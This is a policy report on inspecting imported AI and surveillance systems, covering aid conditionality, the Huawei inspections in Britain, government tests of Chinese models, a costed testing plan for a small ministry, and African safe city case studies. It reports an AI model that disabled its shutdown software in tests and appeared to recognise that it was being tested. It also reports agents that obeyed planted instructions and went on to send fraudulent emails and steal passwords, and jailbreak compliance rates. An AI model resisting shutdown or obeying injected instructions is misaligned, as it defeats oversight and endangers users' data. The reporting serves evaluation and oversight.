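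Maroof also separated cheap Chinese development loans and grants from lending on more commercial terms. Only the cheap loans and grants reduced the Bank's conditions in Africa. If technology exports work the same way, a subsidised loan for a safe city system would put more pressure on rival suppliers than ordinary export credit would.

Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, studied World Bank loans worldwide from 2005 to 2018 and found that Chinese aid had no significant effect on the number of conditions. But countries that voted least like the United States at the United Nations received about 30% more conditions than those that voted most like it. A Bank official also told Clark and Dolan that in 2012 the staff had decided to reduce the usual number of conditions per loan from 10–11 to 7–8. Because Chinese lending was growing, someone could easily mistake the effect of that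 decision for an effect of competition. The decision is unlikely to explain Hernandez's result, though, because the model removed changes common to all countries.

The findings may be mixed because borrowers resist only the conditions that threaten them. McLean tested this in *Negotiating over Transparency*, using several hundred World Bank loans made between 2004 and 2017. Governments that voted more like China, or had more Chinese projects, accepted fewer conditions overall and fewer on public administration, such as a requirement to adopt a budget transparency code. A voting record one standard deviation further from China's was associated with 1.1 more public administration conditions. Loans with any such conditions had an average of 2.1.

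McLean's result is the most relevant to inspection, because a government that publishes its spending is easier to audit. But a leader who dislikes scrutiny may both vote with China and refuse transparency conditions, so the same pattern could appear even if the Bank never worries about losing the loan to China. The model accounts for lasting differences between countries, but a change of leader could still affect both the votes and the conditions.

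All these studies count conditions. Winter et al. (2025), in *Reassessing World Bank conditionality*, point out that researchers use the count to measure how onerous a loan is, although some conditions are harder to meet than others. Maroof notes that Peru had to privatise its electricity generation company, which is far harder than publishing monthly budget reports, as Lesotho promised to do. If the Bank dropped five easy conditions and kept one hard one, it would appear much more lenient by this count.

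### What follows for AI exports

The aid studies modestly support the claim that a rival can loosen conditions, mainly in Africa and mainly when the rival's money is cheap. The World Bank had a motive to compete that AI exporters share, because its staff's reputations depend partly on lending the money set aside for their region, much as a sales team's depend on orders.

The conditions on a World Bank loan restrict the borrower, whereas a right to audit an AI system restricts the supplier. The aid studies are therefore better evidence about conditions a buyer would resist, such as a ban on using cameras against protesters, than about safeguards the buyer would want, such as audit rights.

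### Models that nobody has to buy

An open-weight model can spread without a sale, so the developer has no chance to negotiate conditions. The developer can put restrictions in the licence, but usually cannot see who is running the model or what for.

Alibaba says its open-weight models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Google had 418 million in 2026 and Meta 227 million, according to Hugging Face, the main public repository. The comparison is rough, because Alibaba supplied its own figure. The company also counts more than 300,000 models that others have derived from its Qwen models. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) cites a Hugging Face figure of about half that number. Even by the lower count, Qwen is well ahead of Google's models, which have 83,000 derivatives.

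Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the same model thousands of times, while a ministry can serve a whole country from one copy. Figures by country are scarce, and the available ones mix open-weight models with hosted services, such as the free chatbot from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world*, which draws on a Microsoft report, puts DeepSeek's market share at the end of 2025 at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and about 43% in Russia. The leading American chatbots are mostly unavailable in those three countries, so these shares are a poor guide to what buyers choose when they have alternatives.

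No one seems to have counted the governments that run open-weight models. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, expect the spread of Chinese models to affect AI safety and governance, and advise policymakers to study how people use them. The numbers that matter for inspection would be how many ministries run a model on their own machines, how many rent it from a contractor and how many have tested it.

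Free models also change the bargaining over hosted ones. If an American supplier insists on training or restricts what the police may do with its model, a customer with some engineers can download a substitute. In the worked example, a supplier behaves well partly because it fears losing later orders. The developer of a free model earns nothing from downloads, so it loses little revenue when a user leaves, unless that user also rents its cloud services. The government gets the weights, but it still needs staff to examine them and often has no supplier to hold liable.

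### Why developers switch

African developers seem to choose between Chinese and American models on practical grounds. Munga describes Sunflower, a Ugandan language model that covers several languages. Its developer built it on Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight model Gemma for newer work. The small versions of Gemma cost about the same to train, but they fit on a phone and need less computing power to run. They can also handle speech, which matters where many people cannot read.

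This is only one developer, but it shows that Chinese suppliers do not necessarily keep the users they win. Munga argues that African developers are choosing what China offers rather than China itself, and that better American products could win them over. None of the reasons given for the switch concerns safety. If other developers choose in the same way, spending on safety tests will gain a supplier few users unless the tests also improve the product.

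The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* is more encouraging, listing the ability to audit a model among the reasons for adopting open ones, along with privacy, control and cost. The organisation promotes open software, so it has an interest in presenting users of open models as careful. Its figures show that running an open model has become 6 to 50 times cheaper in three years, which is a strong financial motive for adoption.

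Easy switching also means inspectors have to repeat their tests more often, because a developer can move a service from Qwen to Gemma without changing its name or interface.

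## Technical tests: what an inspector can find out about an imported system

What a ministry can learn about an imported system depends on how much access it has and who does the inspection. If the best-equipped inspectors can't settle a question after months of work with the supplier's cooperation, a small ministry won't either. But many of the things a ministry needs to know are easier to find out, such as how often a chatbot gives pensioners the wrong answer.

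### Britain and Huawei

Britain's inspection of Huawei is probably the most thorough examination of a foreign supplier that any government has publicly described. It covered telephone and broadband equipment, which is not AI but is similarly hard to inspect because the software is complicated and the supplier keeps changing it. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between the company and the British government. Huawei owned HCSEC, but the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say on which products HCSEC examined.

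The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). Six people resigned that year, and at one point only 34 were left. Replacing them was slow because every recruit needed the same security clearance as an intelligence officer, which typically took six months. The centre still completed 42 evaluations of single products in 2019 and four of larger parts of the operators' networks.

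Huawei gave the inspectors its source code, the instructions its programmers had written. But equipment runs a binary, a machine-readable file built from source code, and clean source code doesn't show that the equipment is safe if the installed binary was built from different code. The inspectors therefore had to build the binary themselves and compare it with the installed one. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes the aim of being able to do this "routinely". After nine years, the centre had matched eight product builds, and the NCSC still regarded each match as a bespoke project.

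Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, so the inspectors had to analyse each version separately. Huawei said that all five came from a global product line, but the HCSEC Oversight Board had no evidence of this and could not rely on inspections in other countries. A small state that hopes to benefit from someone else's tests could face the same problem, because it would first have to show that it had bought the same product.

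With an AI model, it is easier to check that two copies match. Anyone who has the weights can compute a short fingerprint of the file, and if two copies have the same fingerprint, they are almost certainly identical. But the weights are harder to read, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way the staff in Banbury read code. The buyer of a hosted model does not have the weights, so it cannot even compute the fingerprint.

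In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board told the government that the centre had provided assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment were sufficiently mitigated. By 2018 the board could offer only "limited assurance", as it did again in 2020. The inspectors kept finding basic faults, such as default passwords and outdated components. In 2019 they found critical weaknesses in broadband equipment, and Huawei's fix introduced another major fault. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state was responsible.

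The NCSC attributed the rise in reported faults in 2019 partly to the inspectors' growing skill, so the harsher verdict does not prove that the equipment had got worse. A well-inspected supplier may therefore look worse than one that nobody checks.

The inspectors could get individual faults fixed but had much less influence on how Huawei wrote software. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* found that Huawei had fixed every weakness the centre reported in 2020, but that overall quality had not improved. In the worked example, a high chance of detection was enough to make the seller supply the safe system. Here, the inspectors caught a great deal, but Huawei still did not deliver the quality they expected, perhaps because repairing faults for one country cost much less than changing how the whole company worked.

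American trade restrictions also weakened the inspection. When the United States put Huawei's British company on a trade blacklist in 2019, the centre went on the list too and had trouble getting some test equipment. Huawei then began to replace American components, which gave the inspectors more hardware to analyse. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it feared that tighter American rules would prevent it from giving enough assurance about them. This is a rare public case of a government turning down products because it could no longer inspect them well enough.

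### METR and Anthropic

The AI developer Anthropic has recently given some outside inspectors unusually deep access. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed, among other things, the risk that its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. The company judged this risk low. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October.

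In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

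Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government that read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages from it, but did neither.

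METR had much more access when it examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which could make dangerous models arrive sooner. It interviewed employees and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

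The two reviews dealt with different risks, so they do not prove that deeper access leads to a harsher verdict. But they do show that an inspector who sees more confidential material may be able to publish less about it. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review based on a single document, but its redactions to METR's work on the internal data limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration.

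### What each level of access allows

The Huawei centre and METR both had access that ordinary customers do not get. The table shows what each kind of access to an AI model allows.

| Access | What an inspector can do with it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Count errors and refusals, and compare languages or groups of users | Any customer |
| Weights | Keep one version fixed, test it in private, study its inner workings | Anyone, if the model is open-weight; otherwise only the developer |
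| Training records and internal test results | Check whether the model practised on the test questions, and what the developer found but did not publish | The developer and a few evaluators it chooses |
| Staff interviews | Learn which records exist, what went wrong and what worried the people who built the model | The developer and a few evaluators it chooses |

A ministry that buys a hosted model typically gets only the first kind of access. The supplier can read the ministry's test questions and may train the model on them before the ministry reuses them. A ministry with an open-weight model can keep its questions secret, but still needs people who can interpret the results. Neither ministry is likely to see the training records or meet the engineers.

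Most outside assessors are in a similar position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that most assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. The lowest matches current best practice. The second requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level.

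No auditor can prove that a supplier is hiding nothing, so a ministry would do better to write contracts that require things someone can check, such as the results of specified tests on a specific version of the system. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit finding should lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, which may happen within days or weeks. They also want governments to include audits in procurement, with particularly strong requirements for health and defence. A small buyer could then ask for the audit that a larger customer had already obtained.

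Some evaluators are gaining closer access to developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, describes "embedded evaluators" who could observe training and speak with staff much as an employee can. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The problem is similar to that of who pays for a shared inspectorate, except that here the supplier chooses the inspector and sets the terms.

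Deeper access doesn't remove all doubt. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, and ordinary tests can fail to detect hidden behaviour in models from any country.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Since 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published several evaluations of Chinese models, which are among the most detailed public tests of exported AI by any government. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American AI exports, so it is evaluating its own country's competitors. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said CAISI's first evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The same concern would apply to a Kenyan ministry that relies on American AI.

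The DeepSeek evaluation, published in September 2025, compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. Two of the safety results stand out:

- With a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
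- Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. In a simulation, some of the diverted agents sent out fraudulent emails or stole passwords.

The second result matters more to most ministries. A citizen who wants help with a crime can download an unprotected model elsewhere, but if an agent that handles tax files follows instructions hidden in one of them, it endangers the ministry's own data.

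CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which is a reason to check these numbers. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so another laboratory could repeat the tests that used public benchmarks, but not those that used private ones. The models tested are also old. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that a later DeepSeek model was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by April 2026 and was about eight months behind the leading American models. A model eight months behind in capability is probably still more than able to answer questions about pensions.

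CAISI worked with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on a newer test, of Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Its main tests measured how well the model could attack computers:

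- In 41 tasks involving known weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in this field in June. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target. The best models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.
- In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders.

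Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The tests cannot show whether American safeguards work better, because the evaluators had switched off the safeguards on the American closed models to measure what those models could do. This was special access, since customers get those models with the safeguards on. UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary, and they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

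A Chinese group has also tested a Chinese model, with no more access than an ordinary customer. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public interface in October 2026. The new model was safer than earlier versions in several respects. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it disabled the software in only 2%.

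One added sentence removed most of the problem, and any buyer can write such a sentence. The drop also means a test result covers only the instructions the testers used. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

None of these tests would show whether a model knows Kenyan pension law. Governments publish results on cyberattacks and shutdown because those risks concern them at home. These results can still help a buyer rule out a model, and they would be more useful if one institute ran the same tests on every supplier's newest models and published the results in one table.

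The US government is arranging more relevant checks for its own purchases. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, lists an agreement for CAISI to support the evaluation of AI during federal procurement. The American exports programme did not ask applicants for any comparable test on behalf of foreign governments.

### Whether results carry over to other languages

Suppliers often publish safety results in English, but a buyer's citizens may speak another language. In December 2025, CAISI published the results of asking an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line. The model's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A ministry with many Chinese-speaking citizens would have missed most of the problem by testing in English, and a Peruvian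 ministry would have overestimated it by relying on the Chinese result.

These four languages have plenty of digital text for training. Swahili and Telugu have far less, and safeguards may be weaker in such languages because developers have fewer training examples and fewer staff who would notice a failure.

Kenya helped test this in 2025, in the joint exercise mentioned earlier. Singapore's AI safety institute led it, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, South Korea and Britain also took part. The participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. An AI model and human reviewers both graded the answers.

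The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, so a supplier's English results are not a reliable guide to how a system will behave in other languages. The reliability of the AI grader also varied, which is more troublesome. A ministry that uses AI to grade answers in Swahili may get a reassuring score because the grader has misunderstood them. The exercise covered only two models, so a buyer cannot use it to estimate the gap in another product. Translated prompts can also miss local dangers, as the Indian evaluators found with caste.

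An average score across languages can hide a poor score in one of them. CAISI reports that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 82.2% on a general-knowledge test translated into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. A model could get about the same average with 84% in thirteen languages and only 60% in Yoruba. A Nigerian ministry should therefore ask for the Yoruba score.

### What a small team could check

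Suppose a social security ministry is buying a hosted chatbot that answers questions about pensions and benefits in the official language and in a less-resourced local one. It assigns two officials, one who can program and one who knows the benefit rules, to test the chatbot for two months, and hires bilingual reviewers by the hour. The prices and working times below are invented. Reviewers cost $8 an hour, each official costs $2,000 a month, and each message to the model costs 2 cents.

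| Check | Size | Hours hired | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 400 real questions in both languages | 300 | $2,400 |
| Refusals | 150 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that look similar, in both languages | 110 | $880 |
| Longer conversations | 120 conversations of eight messages | 40 | $320 |
| Changes to the model | 100 questions in both languages, every week for a year | 104 | $832 |
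| Officials' salaries | Two people for two months | | $8,000 |
| Messages to the model | 12,760 | | $255 |
| Total | | 554 | $12,687 |

The model accounts for 2% of the cost, and nearly all the rest pays for people. El Salvador's $75 million loan for its health app would cover this programme more than 5,000 times. Testing a diagnostic app would cost more, because doctors would have to grade the answers.

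For the accuracy check, the benefits expert takes real questions from the ministry's call centre, and the reviewers write the correct answers before anyone sees the chatbot's. Two reviewers then grade each chatbot answer separately. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. If the error rate is 10% in the official language and 15% in the local one, the gap is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The ministry should also test its own clerks on some of the questions, because a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time would be an improvement on clerks who are wrong 15% of the time.

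A much smaller test can still catch a large difference in quality. In the worked example, the basic system failed 20% of the time and the safe one 5%. If they answered questions wrongly at the same rates, the ministry could ask 40 questions and reject any system that got five or more wrong. It would catch the basic system 92% of the time and wrongly reject the safe one about 5% of the time. The penalty alone was enough to keep the seller honest if the chance of detection was at least 23%. A small ministry can therefore easily inspect well enough when faults show up in ordinary answers.

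The refusal check needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a chatbot that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic recommends measuring both kinds of mistake and testing longer conversations, since a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. If the chatbot complied with 8% of the harmful requests in the official language and 20% in the local one, 150 requests would be enough to show that its safeguards were weaker in the local language.

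Once the programmer has compared an AI model's judgement with the reviewers' in both languages, the model can be used to flag changed answers in the weekly check. The team should use ordinary accounts and regularly replace some questions, so that the supplier cannot recognise the test or prepare the chatbot for it. The contract must allow this testing, because some suppliers' terms restrict it.

Rare errors are much harder to measure. If the reviewers find no dangerous answers among 400 in the local language, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%. At 20,000 questions a month in that language, that would mean up to 150 dangerous answers a month. To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 answers without a dangerous one. Grading them would take 5,000 hours and cost $40,000, about three times the cost of the whole programme. A cheaper method is to let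 citizens report bad answers and to investigate every report, but people will not report an answer if they do not know it is wrong.

The team also could not tell how well the chatbot would withstand a skilled attacker, because testing that takes specialists like those at CAISI. If the supplier let them download the weights, they could keep the tested version running and would not need the weekly check. But they would have to rent computing power, which could cost more in a month than the whole programme.

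Even with the weights, the team could not find out what the developer had learned from its own tests and left out of the brochure. With the hosted chatbot, it also could not tell whether the supplier kept citizens' questions or used them to train other products. The contract can forbid both, but only someone with access to the supplier's servers and staff can check whether it complied.

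## Case reports: policing, data centres and public services

Hardly any of the best-documented problems with imported systems involve the everyday mistakes that a small team can measure. More often, nobody budgeted for maintenance, or an auditor could not read the contract. In some cases, the technology seems to have worked, but the government used it to do harm.

### Eleven African countries

In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network published a study of safe city systems in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The governments had spent at least $2 billion on these systems, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria spent more than $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million.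 The researchers found no spending figures for two of the countries and only incomplete figures for the other nine.

Nyabiage reports in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries. In a typical financing arrangement described in Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026), the Export-Import Bank of China lends $250 million at a low rate, on condition that the borrower buys cameras from Hikvision and a control centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. The loan is a large part of the appeal. In remarks reprinted by Fortune (2016), an analyst at the Computer Society of Zambia said that African governments had no money for telecommunications projects and that China was winning the contracts with its loans.

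In CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, Wairagala Wakabi, who edited the study with Tony Roberts, says these packages leave governments dependent on outside firms for maintenance, management and upgrades. Parliaments rarely learn how the systems work or who can see the data. Wakabi wants governments to require independent human rights assessments before introducing them. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* reports that the study also recommends limits on how long suppliers may keep data and easy ways for people to complain about errors.

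Chinese firms are less dominant in surveillance as a whole than in street cameras. An earlier study by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) also covered the interception of phone calls and internet traffic. *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (IDS, 2023) reports that Ghana, Malawi, Morocco, Nigeria and Zambia were together spending $1bn a year on contracts with American, British, Chinese, EU and Israeli companies. The researchers used only public sources, such as procurement notices and company press releases, so their list leaves out secret contracts.

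### Nigeria's idle network

TechAfrica News (2026) traces the Nigerian figure to a single contract, for a National Public Security Communication System. AidData, a research group that keeps a database of Chinese loans, gives the terms in *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer’s credit for Nigeria National Public Security*. The government signed the $470 million contract with ZTE in August 2010. The Export-Import Bank of China lent 85% of the price at 2.5% interest over 20 years, with a seven-year grace period.

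ZTE supplied about 2,000 solar-powered cameras for Abuja and Lagos, but the project also included a national radio and phone network with 675 base stations and capacity for 1.5 million lines, a video conferencing system, police databases and an emergency call system. AidData does not give a price for each part, but the cameras cannot have cost close to the full $470 million. Software in 2010 was also poor at recognising faces in street video. The study therefore almost certainly exaggerates in describing this money as spending on face and number-plate recognition.

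ZTE finished the work in about 2012. The network then lay idle for years because it cost too much to run, and vandals damaged it badly. The News Agency of Nigeria reported that motorists had knocked down or destroyed almost all the camera equipment. By the end of 2020, Nigeria had paid about $181 million in principal and interest and still owed $307 million.

The House of Representatives investigated the award in 2011, and a federal court ordered an anti-corruption agency to investigate it in 2014. AidData records no finding against ZTE. The evidence that the network failed is much stronger than the evidence of corruption. An official could have predicted the failure by working out the annual running costs before the government signed, which would have required accounting skills rather than expertise in AI.

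### The contracts Mauritius's auditor could not read

Mauritius's Safe City project began with an unsolicited bid from Huawei in 2015, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer’s credit for Safe City Project*. In December 2017 the police signed two 20-year leases with the partly state-owned Mauritius Telecom, which hired Huawei to do the work. One lease covered cameras and a command centre for $410 million, and the other covered radios for $46 million. The Export-Import Bank of China lent Mauritius Telecom $73.7 million at 2%, and the government guaranteed the loan.

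The $456 million in spending attributed to Mauritius is the combined value of the two leases. The annual fee for the cameras is $16.6 million for seven years and $21.6 million for the next thirteen, so on this schedule the government had paid well under half of the total by March 2026. Nigeria and Mauritius make up nearly half of the study's $2 billion, which is better read as the value of the contracts the researchers could find than as money already spent on AI.

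Mauritius's audit office tried to examine the Safe City project and published what happened. The police refused to hand over the two leases because of their confidentiality clauses, although the constitution gives the director of audit access to all public accounts. The auditors saw only extracts. L'Express' *Rapport de l'Audit- Safe City* (2021) reports that, without the documents, they could not verify payments of about 760 million rupees (roughly $19 million). The audit office called the clauses constitutionally questionable, and the police asked the attorney general for advice.

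Both parties to these clauses, the police force and the telephone company, were Mauritian. A Chinese law requiring exporters to accept audits might therefore not have helped Mauritian auditors get the contracts they needed. The Mauritian government could have prevented the problem by telling the police not to sign.

Even without the leases, the auditors found that by January 2021, 18 months after the system was due, the police had carried out acceptance tests at only 756 of 2,000 surveillance camera sites. One of seven local command centres was in service. Nobody had finalised the agreement for hosting the servers, and police staff were supervising the project without an outside consultant.

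However, someone had checked the deliveries. One cause of delay listed by AidData was that the serial numbers on some cameras did not match the technical specifications. Finding the mismatch required only comparing labels with a list, which a buyer can do without engineers.

Accounts conflicted over who held the video. The government said that the police had custody of it, but police officers testified in court that Mauritius Telecom did. The company replied that the data was at the Government Online Centre, a public body. Until they settle this, an inspector will not know whom to ask for the logs.

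In a separate complaint in August 2026, the politician Dev Sunassy asked the Financial Crimes Commission to investigate the renewal of the contract for the central software and servers. Le Mauricien's *FCC* reports that Sunassy, citing a whistleblower, alleged that the authorities chose the more expensive of two bids, at about 700 million rupees more. This may have been favouritism, or the more expensive bid may have offered better quality. The public cannot tell which explanation is right without the technical scores.

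### Uganda and Zambia

Uganda bought its CCTV cameras from Huawei in 2019 for $126 million. Police said the system would slash violent crime, according to Reuters' *Uganda's cash-strapped cops spend $126 million on CCTV from Huawei* (2019). Unwanted Witness' *Surveillance State Parliament Endorses Unregulated Surveillance* reports that parliament had approved a $104 million loan for the project from Standard Chartered, a British bank, so Huawei seems to have won this order without a Chinese state loan. The contract is secret, and Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda* could not establish how much data the company would keep.

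The cameras soon had problems. In Sunday Monitor's *Mega CCTV project called into question*, a member of parliament complains that the police could not produce pictures of the people who killed a police officer near a camera. A police commissioner blames dust and rain and asks for timely maintenance.

In May 2026 President Yoweri Museveni ordered three senior officials to go on leave while investigators looked into the maintenance of the cameras. *Top officials in police, Internal Affairs under probe in CCTV payment scandal* (Entebbe News, 2026) quotes from the president's letter. After foreign sanctions hit Huawei in 2019, the interior ministry gave the maintenance work to a Ugandan firm, Dealan Associates. The finance ministry eventually found 31.37 billion shillings for the work, but officials allegedly held up the payments to demand kickbacks through a middleman. Nobody has yet proved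 this in court. Hiring a local firm ended the dependence on a foreign supplier for maintenance, but it did not produce a working maintenance contract.

The Wall Street Journal alleged in August 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan security officers get into the encrypted messages of Robert Kyagulanyi, the singer and opposition politician known as Bobi Wine, after the officers had failed to do so themselves. The police then broke up planned rallies and arrested Kyagulanyi and dozens of supporters. In Zambia, according to the same investigation, Huawei employees helped the authorities get into the phones and Facebook pages of opposition bloggers and locate them.

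Huawei rejected the report entirely and said it had never engaged in hacking. The Journal relied mainly on unnamed security officials, and found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew of the help or that its products had any special feature that enabled the spying. The Zambian case is somewhat stronger, because a spokesman for the ruling party confirmed on the record that Huawei worked with the telecommunications regulator to track down people who spread "fake news". Later accounts add less evidence than they seem to. For example, Kisakye, writing in Uganda's *Observer*, describes a report by the campaign group Unwanted Witness that repeats the claim about Kyagulanyi and links it to mass arrests around the 2021 election.

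If the reports are accurate, no test of the equipment would have prevented the harm, since the customer had asked for the help. A log of everything the supplier's technicians did might have exposed it, but only to a judge or parliamentary committee with the power to read the log.

Uganda could turn to suppliers in more than one state. In July 2021 it announced an agreement with a Russian company, Joint Stock Company Global Security, to track vehicles through electronic number plates. The company and the government would operate the system together, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda rights concerns over license plate tracking* (2023). A Chinese refusal to help the police would have protected Ugandans only if Russian and other suppliers had also refused.

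### Defects that a review found

The clearest case of technical faults comes from Papua New Guinea. Huawei built a national data centre in Port Moresby, which opened in 2018, with a loan of about $53 million from the Export-Import Bank of China. In 2020 the Australian Financial Review published the findings of an Australian-funded review of the centre. Central switches were outside the firewalls, so an intruder could have entered remotely without setting off an alarm. The firewalls had been out of support since 2016, and experts already considered the encryption broken. Huawei replied that the project complied with industry standards and the customer's requirements.

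The defects could equally be the result of carelessness or deliberate spying, though the newspaper treated them as a sign of spying. British inspectors attributed the faults they found in Huawei's telephone equipment to carelessness. Australia had reasons to publicise the defects, because it was competing with China for influence in the Pacific and had paid for an undersea cable to keep Huawei from building it. However, another engineer can check the claim about the firewall's age.

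Huawei's reply also points to a weakness on the buyer's side. If the customer's requirements did not include firewalls that the manufacturer still supported, Huawei could meet them with obsolete ones. A network engineer with a list of the equipment could have raised the problem at delivery, before the government accepted the building and the debt. The centre later decayed for lack of maintenance money, as Nigeria's network had.

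In Lahore, Pakistan, the safe city authority found unexpected Wi-Fi cards in its camera cabinets. The BBC reported in 2019 that the authority had made Huawei remove them two years earlier because of the potential for misuse. Huawei called the matter a misunderstanding and said the cards were there to provide diagnostic information. Such cards let an engineer check the equipment from the street without opening the cabinet, but they also give an intruder another way in. No one has shown that anybody used the cards to steal video.

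The authority got the suspicious card removed but was less successful at keeping the cameras working. Ilyas (2022) reports in *Two years on, safe city cameras still inoperative* that some had been dead for more than two years by September 2022, and that the company responsible for maintenance had not done its job. Removing a card is a single demand that the supplier can meet in days, whereas repairs need money and a willing contractor every year.

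### Welfare formulas and language models

Jordan's National Aid Fund uses a formula to rank poor families for Takaful, a cash assistance programme that the World Bank finances. The formula weights 57 indicators, such as income, car ownership and electricity use, and does not learn from data. In 2023 Human Rights Watch investigators interviewed applicants who said that it misjudged them. A poor family may, for example, use a lot of electricity because its appliances are old, or own a car because it needs one to fetch water.

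The fund, which is the buyer here, knows the indicators and their weights, but it declined to give the investigators the full list. An applicant who does not know why the formula ranked a neighbour higher can hardly contest the result. Defenders of such formulas answer that the money does not cover every poor family, and that officials who choose by hand also make mistakes and may favour their friends.

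Interviews with people who feel wronged show how the formula can fail but not how often. To estimate the error rate, the fund could visit 200 randomly chosen households it had rejected. If 30 of them were poor enough to qualify, between 10% and 20% of all rejections would probably be wrong. The World Bank could make such visits a condition of its next loan. This would be one of the few conditions that directly protect the people a system is used on, and it would not require the fund to publish the weights.

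African governments have also started to use language models. A 2025 survey of 14 countries by CIPESA, which Wakabi directs, mentions an assistant for South African taxpayers and a chatbot called Service-Wise GPT, which helps Nigerian officials find government documents. The survey lists these among the benefits of AI but gives no error rates. None of the 14 countries had a law specifically on AI, and their data protection authorities often lacked the expertise to audit complex systems.

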